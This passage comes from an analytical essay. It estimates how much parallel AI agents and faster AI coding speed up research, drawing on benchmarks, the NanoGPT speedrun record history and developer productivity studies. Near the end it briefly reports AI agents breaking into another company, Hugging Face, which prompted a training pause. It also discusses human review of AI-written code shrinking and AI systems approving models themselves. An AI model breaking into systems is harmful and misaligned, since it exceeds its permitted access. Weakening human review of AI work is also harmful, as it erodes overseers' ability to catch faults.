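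However, SkyPilot only simulated the sequential search. Its factor of nine equals the ratio of the two experiment rates, 90 an hour in parallel and 10 an hour on one GPU. In 72 hours, one GPU would complete about 720 experiments, close to the number of valid results in the parallel run. The simulated agent therefore seems to have run the same experiments one at a time. If so, the 5 percent measures crashed jobs and idle GPUs, not how far the experiments depended on one another. SkyPilot repeats the ninefold figure in its documentation without mentioning the simulation.

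A real sequential agent would see each result before choosing the next experiment, so it might need far fewer than 720.

| Experiments a sequential agent needs | Time on one GPU (hours) | Speedup from 16 GPUs | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 72 | 9 | 5% |
| 360 | 36 | 4.5 | 17% |
| 180 | 18 | 2.25 | 41% |

The true speedup could also be higher than nine. At one point the agent tested six model widths at once, saw that wider models did better, and lowered the score by another 0.004. SkyPilot thinks a sequential agent might have tried one slightly wider model, seen no benefit and moved on. A search that gets stuck this way could take much longer than 72 hours, or never reach the target.

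The hardware also differed. Three of the 16 GPUs were faster H200s, which ran 9 percent more training steps in five minutes and improved the score of an identical model by about 0.005. The last 490 or so experiments together improved the score by only 0.003. One H100 running the same experiments might never have reached 0.974.

VESSL, a cloud company, claims that four GPUs complete 16 experiments in 40 minutes instead of two hours. That would be a speedup of 3 and a serial fraction (e) of 11 percent. But VESSL says a single GPU runs 12 experiments an hour, so it would finish all 16 in 80 minutes. The speedup is then 2 and e is 33 percent, partly because each job takes three or four minutes to start. VESSL also advertises about five times the throughput, which four identical GPUs can't provide.

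*AutoScientists* (2026) tested both a group of agents and a single agent. The group, split into three teams for architecture, optimizer and training schedule, reached a score of about 0.978 after 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65. The comparison is in experiments rather than time, but it suggests that a group doesn't always waste experiments. The teams also worked simultaneously, so they would save more time than the counts imply.

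### Time to a fixed score in Kaggle competitions

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) includes enough data to compare the times needed to reach the same result. The agents entered 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given data set. Each agent had its own GPU. Whenever it finished an attempt, it took one or two of the better solutions from a shared pool and tried to improve or combine them, without waiting for the other agents. In another version, eight agents shared nothing and began every attempt from scratch. The score is the average percentage of human entries that the agents beat.

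| | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 GPUs, shared solutions | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs, shared solutions | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 GPUs, nothing shared | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four GPUs achieved in 3 hours what one achieved in 24. That is a speedup of 8, which makes the serial fraction e −17 percent. A negative value is impossible under Amdahl's law, which assumes that both teams do the same job, but here the group searched differently. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think that a lone agent tends to get stuck refining one kind of solution, while a group starts with a more varied set of solutions.

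The measurement is also imprecise. Each score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 5. The single-GPU score rose about 5 points each time the running time doubled, so a 5-point error changes the estimated speedup by a factor of two. Lowering the estimate by two standard errors would reduce the speedup from 8 to 2 and make e 33 percent. The uncertainty may be somewhat smaller because both teams faced the same competitions.

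Sharing made a large difference. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of time between the measurements, the eight agents that shared nothing needed about 5 hours to reach the single GPU's 24-hour score, which gives a speedup of 5 and an e of 9 percent. They needed about 21 hours to reach its 72-hour score, which lowers the speedup to 3.4 and raises e to 20 percent. Independent attempts found moderately good solutions quickly, but finding better ones seems to have required building on earlier work.

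Going from four agents to eight helped very little, even with sharing. By the same method, eight agents needed about 22 hours to match what four achieved in 24. Treating this as a doubling of workers gives an e of 80 percent, but noise makes that figure very rough too.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to results for one, two, four and eight agents. In the formula, performance keeps rising as the number of agents grows, but more and more slowly. By this formula, 100 agents would reach the single agent's 24-hour score in 52 minutes, and 1,000 agents would reach it in 31 minutes. But some training programs ran for much longer than that, with a limit of nine hours each. The formula has no term for the length of a run, so it cannot show where extra agents would stop helping.

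### When more time stops helping

Agents that work for longer could in principle make a long sequence of discoveries, but many slow down within hours. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a single agent's gains typically levelled off after about nine hours. After that, it spent more of its effort on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments.

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, traced this to the agents' memory of their own attempts. On a programming problem, a team of four began by changing about 150 lines of code at a time, but was soon changing about 30 and doing a quarter as much reasoning. The researchers then let some stalled agents continue and restarted others with only their best solution. Over the next 30 proposals, a single agent gained 1.6 percent by continuing and 4.5 percent by restarting, and restarting cost about half as much.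 A team gained 1.4 percent by continuing and 9.2 percent by restarting.

They also compared one agent with four on autoresearch, at the same total cost. Both setups averaged 0.980 over three runs. If all the agents worked at the same rate, the four finished in about a quarter of the time, which would put e near zero. But the single agent may have reached its final score well before its budget ran out, in which case the speedup would be smaller. Four agents that shared their results and periodically started afresh reached 0.961.

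These results complicate the use of the Karp–Flatt formula on agents. A group of four agents has four fresh memories as well as more workers, so a lone agent that occasionally cleared its memory might match part of the group's advantage. Some of the apparent benefit of parallel work may come from a memory weakness that better agents will not have.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also compared extra time with extra agents. On a machine learning task with a maximum score of 100, one agent averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for 6 hours, also 12 agent-hours, scored 5.4 points more than one. For this agent, adding a second worker clearly raised the score more than doubling the time did.

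Stronger models can make better use of long periods. The AI company Prime Intellect tested models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-sized model to a set quality as quickly as possible. In the version it used, contestants may change the optimizer and related settings, and they aim for the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models, each run using eight H200s. The next table uses results from the company's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The percentages reported there imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps.

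| Model | Steps saved in the first day | Further steps saved | Total length (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 280 | 284 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 245 | 125 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 118 | 6.1 |

Fable 5 took almost eight more days to repeat its first day's gain. Its returns diminished steeply, but it was still making progress long after nine hours. These figures are each model's best results, and a typical run may have stalled earlier. Prime Intellect varied the model and the time available but not the number of agents, so we can't tell from the results whether eight agents could have done Fable 5's work in a day.

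### Reproducing a chain of discoveries

Each contestant in the speedrun starts from the code of the previous record. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns 19 of these steps into tasks. An agent gets the code for one record and tries to match the next, sometimes with a hint about what the human contestant changed. Its score is the fraction of the human speedup that it recovers. If a record cut training from 30 minutes to 20, an agent that cut it to 26 would score 40 percent.

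Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20 percent on average. With hints, OpenAI's o3-mini did best, recovering 46 percent when given three descriptions, written as pseudocode, plain text and a short paper. These are old models, and agents have since done more than copy existing work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents worked on the optimizer contest for two weeks and did about 10,000 runs. One reached the target in 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the best human entry.

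The older experiment is still useful because it compares parallel with sequential search. Each agent had 20 attempts at a task, which it made either independently, keeping the best, or by building on earlier attempts. With any single hint, the independent attempts generally did as well or better, and 20 machines could have run them all at once, within an hour instead of up to 20 hours. With all three hints, however, o3-mini recovered 46 percent with the best sequential method and 24 percent with independent attempts.

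Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini work through successive records, building on its own code instead of the human record-holder's. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup. Starting from the resulting code, it recovered only about 20 percent of the second, compared with 60 percent when it started from the human version. It recovered none of the third. Parallel attempts could speed up each step, but the agent still needed a good result from one step before it could do the next, so more attempts at the third step would not have repaired the code it inherited from the second.

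### Trammell's proposed experiment

Trammell proposes an experiment to measure how many researchers a field can usefully employ at once. Increasingly large groups of agents would work on a well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, for a fixed period. Comparing their progress would help find the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly that limit rises.

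Suppose the groups work for a week and produce these invented results.

| Agents | Reduction in training time | λ implied by the step from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | |
| 100 | 25% | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 0.02 |

Progress here means the logarithm of the speedup. It is 5.6 times as large with 100 agents as with one. Since 100^0.37 is about 5.6, the parallelization exponent is 0.37 over that range. Beyond 100 agents the exponent falls almost to zero, so the limit on parallelization would be around that number.

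Larger groups would use up the easy improvements even within a week. To account for this, an experimenter could start groups of the same size from different records in the speedrun and measure how much less they achieve from the later ones. The agents would need to be ones that had not learned, in training, the records set after their starting point.

Nobody appears to have run the test as Trammell proposed it. Wang and colleagues came closest, running up to 100 agents for 12 hours, though on different problems from Trammell's. They used a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, and 12 tasks that included writing fast GPU code, formalising a mathematical proof and designing a structure. In one arrangement, the agents worked alone and the experimenters kept the best result. In another, the agents formed teams that shared notes on a forum.

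When agents worked alone, 20 of them achieved between 60 and 94 percent of the gain that about 100 achieved. Wang and colleagues explain this with a model in which scores follow a bell curve. The best of 10 attempts is then on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Extra attempts help least when agents perform consistently, so they added little for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores were high and varied little between runs.

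Large teams did worse than the bell curve would suggest for separate attempts. On all four tasks where the researchers tried a single team of 100, it scored below a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent on the same tasks. Trammell's experiment would look for this kind of turning point, but the forum and the model may have caused this one, rather than the problems.

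Better organisation can improve agents' results. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced GPU programs that ran in 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time than those from independent agents. But Wang and colleagues found that having a manager assign the work made their teams perform worse. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents worked for 104 hours to turn a raw language model into one slightly better than the manufacturer's finished version. *Athanor* identified the narrow range of the agents' ideas as the clearest limit, and better forums or managers would not necessarily widen that range.

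In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent had a physical robot, and larger groups of agents found a successful method for controlling the robots much sooner. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1 percent improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. It proposes comparing agents with people by the budget at which people become the cheaper way to make progress. That comparison includes the cost of both computers and labor, but it does not separate the benefit of extra workers from the benefit of extra time.

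None of these experiments tests thinking speed. Companies sell the same model at two speeds, so an experimenter could compare otherwise identical runs of autoresearch and measure how much sooner the faster model reached a given score. The difference would probably be small because of the time autoresearch spends on training, unless the faster agent used its extra thinking to choose better experiments.

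### Short runs, clear scores and small models

A computer can score the results in all of these experiments. This favors parallel work, because an experimenter can keep the best of a hundred attempts without studying the other ninety-nine. If a person needed a day to judge each result, a hundred attempts would require a hundred days of review. Karpathy expects agents to improve less in areas that are harder to measure. The Decoder quotes him as saying that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse".

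Even a clear score can mislead. VentureBeat reports a concern that many agents working on autoresearch would fit the model to quirks of the test data, and more attempts also give more chances for a lucky score. Between 24 and 72 hours, performance on the real test stayed at about 57 percent when Hambardzumyan and colleagues let their agents judge their own solutions, but rose from 71.8 to 76.0 percent when a fixed, hidden test guided the search.

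Improvements to a small model may not carry over to a large one. METR (2026) warns that training a model with 124 million parameters probably differs greatly from training one with more than 100 billion, and that such training is only one part of AI research.

Short runs also let an agent do many rounds in little time. SkyPilot's agent had time for about 80 six-minute rounds in eight hours. If each experiment took 10 hours, as training a billion-parameter model on eight H100s does, 80 rounds would take more than a month. With ten-week runs, they would take 15 years, regardless of how many agents were available to plan them.

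## What research records and laboratory data show

The agents in these experiments worked for days or weeks on problems that somebody else had chosen. Ordinary research takes years, and few programs keep records detailed enough to reconstruct their dependency graphs. The NanoGPT speedrun is an exception, because record-holders publish their code, the date and usually the training logs. AI laboratories and other software companies have also reported the results of using AI tools to speed up one part of their work. These reports allow a rough estimate of how much the other parts limit the overall speedup.

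### Two years of speed records

Karpathy wrote a program that trains a model of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, in 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) started an open contest to reach the same quality faster on the same hardware. Contestants may change almost anything except the data, but the model's average prediction error on unseen text must not exceed 3.28. By May 2025, 21 records had cut the time to 3 minutes, according to Zhao and colleagues.

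| Date | Record | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 1 (Karpathy's program) | 45 |
| 4 October 2024 | 3 | 24.9 |
| 19 November 2024 | 12 | 5.03 |
| 26 January 2025 | 21 | 2.93 |
| 24 October 2025 | 41 | 2.35 |
| March 2026 | 77 | 1.43 |
| June 2026 | | 1.29 |

The first five rows come from a later edition of *Modded-NanoGPT* and the sixth from METR, which counted 36 contributors up to that point. The last row is the work of an automated system. Yiping Wang (2026) announced that the system had lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), the developer's own account, describes a system that pursues many lines of research at once, proposing an idea, testing it and using the result to choose the next one.

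### Twenty improvements in four rounds

Each contestant starts from the code of the previous record, so the records form a single line, even though the ideas behind them don't. In a dependency graph, we can draw an arrow from one record to another only if the later one changes or needs something the earlier one introduced. For example, record 3 introduced an optimizer called Muon, and records 4 and 6 improved it. Record 12 used FlexAttention, a tool for controlling which earlier tokens a model looks at. FlexAttention came with version 2.5 of the PyTorch software, which record 7 had adopted.

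The table sorts the twenty improvements up to January 2025 by the earliest round in which a team could have tried them if it had known all the ideas in advance. The contestants never drew a dependency graph, so the dependencies used here are inferred from one-line descriptions of the improvements. Someone who knows the code well might add or remove a few.

| Round | Improvements | Examples | Combined speedup |
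|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Muon, PyTorch 2.5, value embeddings (extra learned data about each token) | 5.2 |
| 2 | 5 | better versions of Muon, FlexAttention | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3 | an attention window that widens during training, split value embeddings | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | value embeddings in fewer layers, a mix of long and short attention windows | 1.1 |

Half of the 20 improvements depended only on the original program, and they account for more than half of the progress on a logarithmic scale. The longest chain of dependent improvements has four steps, or five on a stricter reading of the descriptions. If every improvement took equally long to develop, the parallelism would be 20/4, or 5.

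Logical dependence did not determine how long the improvements took, though. One of the longest chains of dependent improvements consists of four successive changes to value embeddings, and contestants set those four records within 13 days in December 2024. All twenty improvements took 243 days.

The order in which ideas were added still affected how much time each one saved. ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, reported a gain of 5.6 seconds in January 2026. About 5.1 seconds came from a new way of representing pairs of neighbouring tokens, which a contestant could have added much earlier. The other half-second came from repairing a fault introduced by an earlier record, which could only happen after that record.

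Earlier progress by one group can also stop another group's idea from working, an effect that a dependency graph does not show. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes how three Yale classmates tried several optimizers that need more than 1,500 training steps to warm up. By then the record run had fewer than 1,500 steps. The optimizers might have helped when runs were longer, and djdumpling thinks they still could in the contest's second track, which uses a larger model.

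### Failures and borrowed ideas

A list of records contains only successes, a survivorship bias that METR warns about. This bias understates the length of the chain as well as the number of attempts. The Yale team's improvement would be one line in the list, but it took at least five rounds of experiments.

The team began with a published technique that removes from each attention result the part that repeats the current token. Applied at full strength in three layers, it narrowly missed the target. In the second round, the strength was learned during training for each part of each layer, and the error fell a little. The learned strengths were low in one layer, so the team tried the technique without that layer, which didn't help. The team then extended the technique to six layers, which improved the model enough to allow a final round with 30 fewer training steps. Each round after the first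 responded to an earlier result.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, written by the contestant who came up with most of the improvements it describes, recommends learning from twenty bad ideas in order to have a good one. If contestants work this way, many records depend on unpublished failures. Four steps is therefore a lower limit on the longest chain of experiments, which could be several times longer.

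The chain also includes other people's work. By METR's classification, ideas that contestants took directly from a paper or a software library made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted ideas contributed a factor of 3.0 and new inventions a factor of 1.6. Even a team of a thousand researchers could not have installed PyTorch 2.5 in May 2024, because it did not exist yet. Muon grew out of an earlier speed contest for image recognition and a draft paper that a colleague sent to Jordan's group. Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, in turn credits the speedrun with many of the improvements in *nanochat*, his own program for training small language models.

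Citations are easy to trace, but they are weak evidence that one result needed another. In 1989 Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian mapped the papers that led to the discovery of DNA's structure and function as a network, and looked for the main path of citations through it. A computer can also find the longest chain of papers in which each cites the one before. But authors cite papers for background, out of courtesy, or to disagree with them. The Yale team names more than a dozen techniques that failed, and in a citation network those links would look the same as the link to the technique that worked. Citations can also miss real dependencies that pass through software or conversation. The time between publications is a poor measure of how long the research took. METR traces the token-pair idea in ClassicLarry's record partly to a method from 2017, but nobody spent the nine years in between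 waiting for a result.

### Minutes of running and months between records

Running each of the first 21 record programs once would take less than four hours in total, and the 243 days between the first and the last are about 1,500 times as long. This comparison leaves out failed attempts and repeated runs, so it does not show that waiting for runs had no effect.

Each program must be run several times because its error varies slightly from run to run. The rules require enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1 percent, that the average error meets the target. Jordan originally waived this requirement for records that only made the same calculation run faster. Later tests showed that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had an average error of 3.281, just above the target. The most likely cause was a small change Jordan had made while re-timing an earlier record, and he let the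 records stand.

The Yale team ran its final version ten times. The average error was 3.27865, which is 0.00135 below the limit, and individual runs typically varied by 0.00105. With that much variation, seven runs would have been enough to satisfy the rule, while a margin half as large would have required 17. Smaller improvements therefore need more runs to confirm, but a team with enough computers can do them all at once.

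The team tried each idea once, which eliminated about a third, and usually ran the survivors eight times. For two dozen ideas, that comes to a total of about 150 runs, or three and a half hours at 80 seconds each. Compiling each new version of the code takes up to seven minutes, which could add almost three hours. If each of the first 21 records had required 200 runs as long as the record itself, one after another on one machine, the runs would have taken 33 days, or 13 percent of the 243 days.

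Waiting for runs therefore had little effect on when contestants set these records. Two gaps of about four months each, one before Muon and one before record 22, made up almost two thirds of the first year. A run took 31 minutes during the first gap and 3 minutes during the second.

Much of the remaining 87 percent was probably time when nobody was working on the problem, rather than thinking time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, for example, is by someone who does not work in AI and took part in his free time. Suppose all the contestants together spent 800 hours thinking and coding in those 243 days. The 33 days of runs also come to about 800 hours, so even infinitely fast thinkers on one machine could only have halved the total of 1,600 hours. Nobody recorded the hours spent thinking and coding, so the runs' real share of the working time is unknown. When an agent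 works without breaks, as in autoresearch, even five-minute runs take up most of the cycle.

Short runs also changed how people worked. The same contestant stopped trying to predict whether an idea would succeed, and now asks only whether it is plausible before testing it. This is sensible when a test takes two minutes, but if a run took ten weeks, a month of thought that prevented one mistaken run would save time. How speedrun contestants divide their time between thinking and running therefore depends partly on the length of their runs, and researchers with longer runs would divide it differently.

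### What small runs found for larger models

The second track tests whether a research program can do the serial part of its work on a problem that takes less compute. It uses a model with 350 million parameters, and the starting code took 5.8 hours to reach the target. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the code from the small track and reached the target in 29.3 minutes, so a single record made the second track 12 times as fast. The small track had become 15 times as fast by then. Contestants had already found most of the improvements for the larger model on the small track, where no run took longer than 45 minutes.

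The benefit was smaller when Jordan scaled the code of 18 October 2024 up to 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting model matched a GPT-2 model of that size and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 using Karpathy's program, which is 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the same code was about 3.5 times as fast. These figures measure slightly different things, since the first compares the cost of reaching a test score and the second compares the time taken to reach a given error. Muon has also been used on much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, according to METR. But the speedrun does not show how many ideas that would help larger models were discarded because they did not help a small one.

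### Amdahl's law in reverse

For most research there is no list of steps. But if one activity becomes faster and we know how much faster the whole job becomes, we can work out how large that activity was. Suppose an activity takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, while the rest stays the same. The job then takes 1 − p + p/s of its former time. If the whole job is S times as fast, this equals 1/S, and therefore

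p = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/s).

The remainder, 1 − p, is the Karp–Flatt serial fraction with s in place of the number of workers.

The best data for this calculation come from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and matched users of AI tools with similar non-users. Developers with autocomplete recorded 40 percent more changes to their code. Adding interactive agents raised the gain to 140 percent, and agents that work on their own raised it to 180 percent. Finished products increased much less; MIT Sloan puts the gains at 50 percent for projects and 30 percent for releases.

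If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast (s = 2.8) and the whole job becomes 1.3 times as fast (S = 1.3), Amdahl's law implies that coding is 36 percent of the work. Instant coding would then make the whole job at most 1.56 times as fast. These estimates depend heavily on which output we count.

| Output | Growth | Implied share of coding | Limit with instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1.5 times | 52% | 2.1 times |
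| Releases, according to MIT Sloan | 1.3 times | 36% | 1.56 times |
| Releases, according to LeadDev | 1.2 times | 26% | 1.35 times |

LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, also reports that autonomous agents increased the number of lines written by 741 percent. Using lines instead of recorded changes lowers the 36 percent to 26 percent. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. If output is measured by total use, S is 1 and the formula gives coding a share of zero. That would mean only that the extra apps added nothing people wanted, since developers clearly spend some of their day coding.

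Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks later in production. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort (the σ of the growth models) of 0.25, well below the 0.5 that corresponds to Amdahl's law. If coding and the rest of the work combine with an elasticity of 0.25, the same figures of 2.8 and 1.3 imply a limit of 1.33 instead of 1.56, so developers would already have nearly all the benefit that faster coding alone can bring.

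### Output per month and time to finish

The formula applies only when s and S compare the time needed for the same job. Demirer and colleagues measured output over a period, which can change by a different factor. Suppose a developer takes two weeks to write each release, which then waits eight weeks for testing and approval while the developer writes others. The developer completes one release every two weeks. If AI halves the writing time, output doubles, but each release still takes nine weeks instead of ten. With s = 2 and S = 2, the formula would put coding at 100 percent of the work, although it took only 20 percent of the original ten weeks.

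The error can go the other way if developers use AI to write code they would not otherwise have written. The number of changes then overstates how much faster the necessary coding became. So 36 percent is a rough estimate of how much coding limits output in ordinary software development, not a measurement of the critical path. AI research also has to wait for training runs, in addition to everything that delays a software release.

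*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) measured delays directly at a company that had adopted a "2x mandate" for its engineers. Engineers there submit each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the product. After the mandate, pull requests written with AI took about 20 percent longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance, and 22 percent longer overall. These figures compare changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. Reviewers left about 9 percent more comments on the AI-written changes but did not ask for more rounds of revision, so the extra time seems to have gone into reading the changes.

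The company responded by having people review a smaller share of pull requests, rather than by reviewing faster. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Late in the study, the company also let some changes through automatically. This removed a dependency from the graph and sped up the work, but the harm depends on how many faults human reviewers would have caught.

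Public AI projects show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed software from 224 organizations and found traces of AI in 17 percent of pull requests by the end of the period. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without such traces. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis controlled for contributor. Among contributors the study classes as "fleet operators", the human review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Some AI-written code leaves no trace, so these comparisons may miss part of the difference.

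### Laboratories' figures about themselves

The most striking numbers about AI research come from companies that sell AI systems. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa used this figure to estimate their productivity. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

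In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, however, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. If an agent stops at midnight with a question and its supervisor answers at 9 a.m., the task takes nine hours longer, however fast the agent works. Other agents can do other work while it waits, but they can't finish this task sooner.

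Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, despite its eightfold increase in code. With s = 8 and S below 2, the reverse formula puts coding at less than 57 percent of whatever determines that pace. This upper limit is loose because progress also depends on computing power, which grew over the same years. A post from Redwood Research argued that engineers could be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because easily produced code includes a lot of low-value code. One reader objected that good engineers would not let such code into the product.

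Outsiders can check a little of this. Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex and asked three AI models to estimate how long one experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor made changes that were estimated to take that engineer more than 24 hours. This supports the claim of large gains on some days, but the time estimates come from AI models, and the analysis does not show how often the work led to an earlier research result.

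Independent experiments are also biased. In 2025 METR tried to repeat its study of developers, in which a random half of the tasks had to be done without AI. METR (2026) reports that more developers now refuse to take part under that condition, even at $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study is therefore losing the people and tasks for which AI helps most, so it probably underestimates AI's benefit. Companies and their staff tend to overestimate it. The true benefit probably lies between the two sets of estimates, but neither is reliable enough to show where.

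Even a clear acceleration in AI capabilities would not show how much AI had contributed to it. METR points out that researchers would first have to estimate how much of the progress comes from research and development. The next step is to determine whether the feedback from better AI to faster research is strong enough to sustain itself. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill discuss this in a note for METR on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

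The figures for coding show why that condition is demanding. If coding is 36 percent of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.30. A second improvement of the same size speeds it up by a further factor of 1.12, and a third by 1.05. The feedback from coding alone therefore fades within a few steps. It can continue only if AI systems also take over other parts of research or find ways to shorten the experiments. Anthropic's 26 percent, if an independent measurement confirmed it, would be evidence that AI systems are taking over those other parts.

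### Waiting for permission

Some delays are deliberate. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. A two-week pause before the final run would lengthen the six-step program from 28 days to 42 for ordinary researchers, and from 18.3 days to 32.3 for researchers who think thirty times as fast. The faster researchers' speedup would therefore fall from 1.53 times to 1.30 times, and adding more of them would not change either speedup.

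Unlike a pause, a safety review includes work that AI systems could speed up. A thousand copies could run a thousand tests of a new model at once, and faster thinkers could interpret the results sooner. But if the rules require people to read the findings, or to watch the model in limited use for a month before releasing it, that time stays on the critical path. A laboratory could remove it by letting AI systems approve the model, much as the company with the mandate did with its code. Whether that is acceptable depends on how far people trust those systems, and extra copies of them would not provide independent evidence that they can be trusted.
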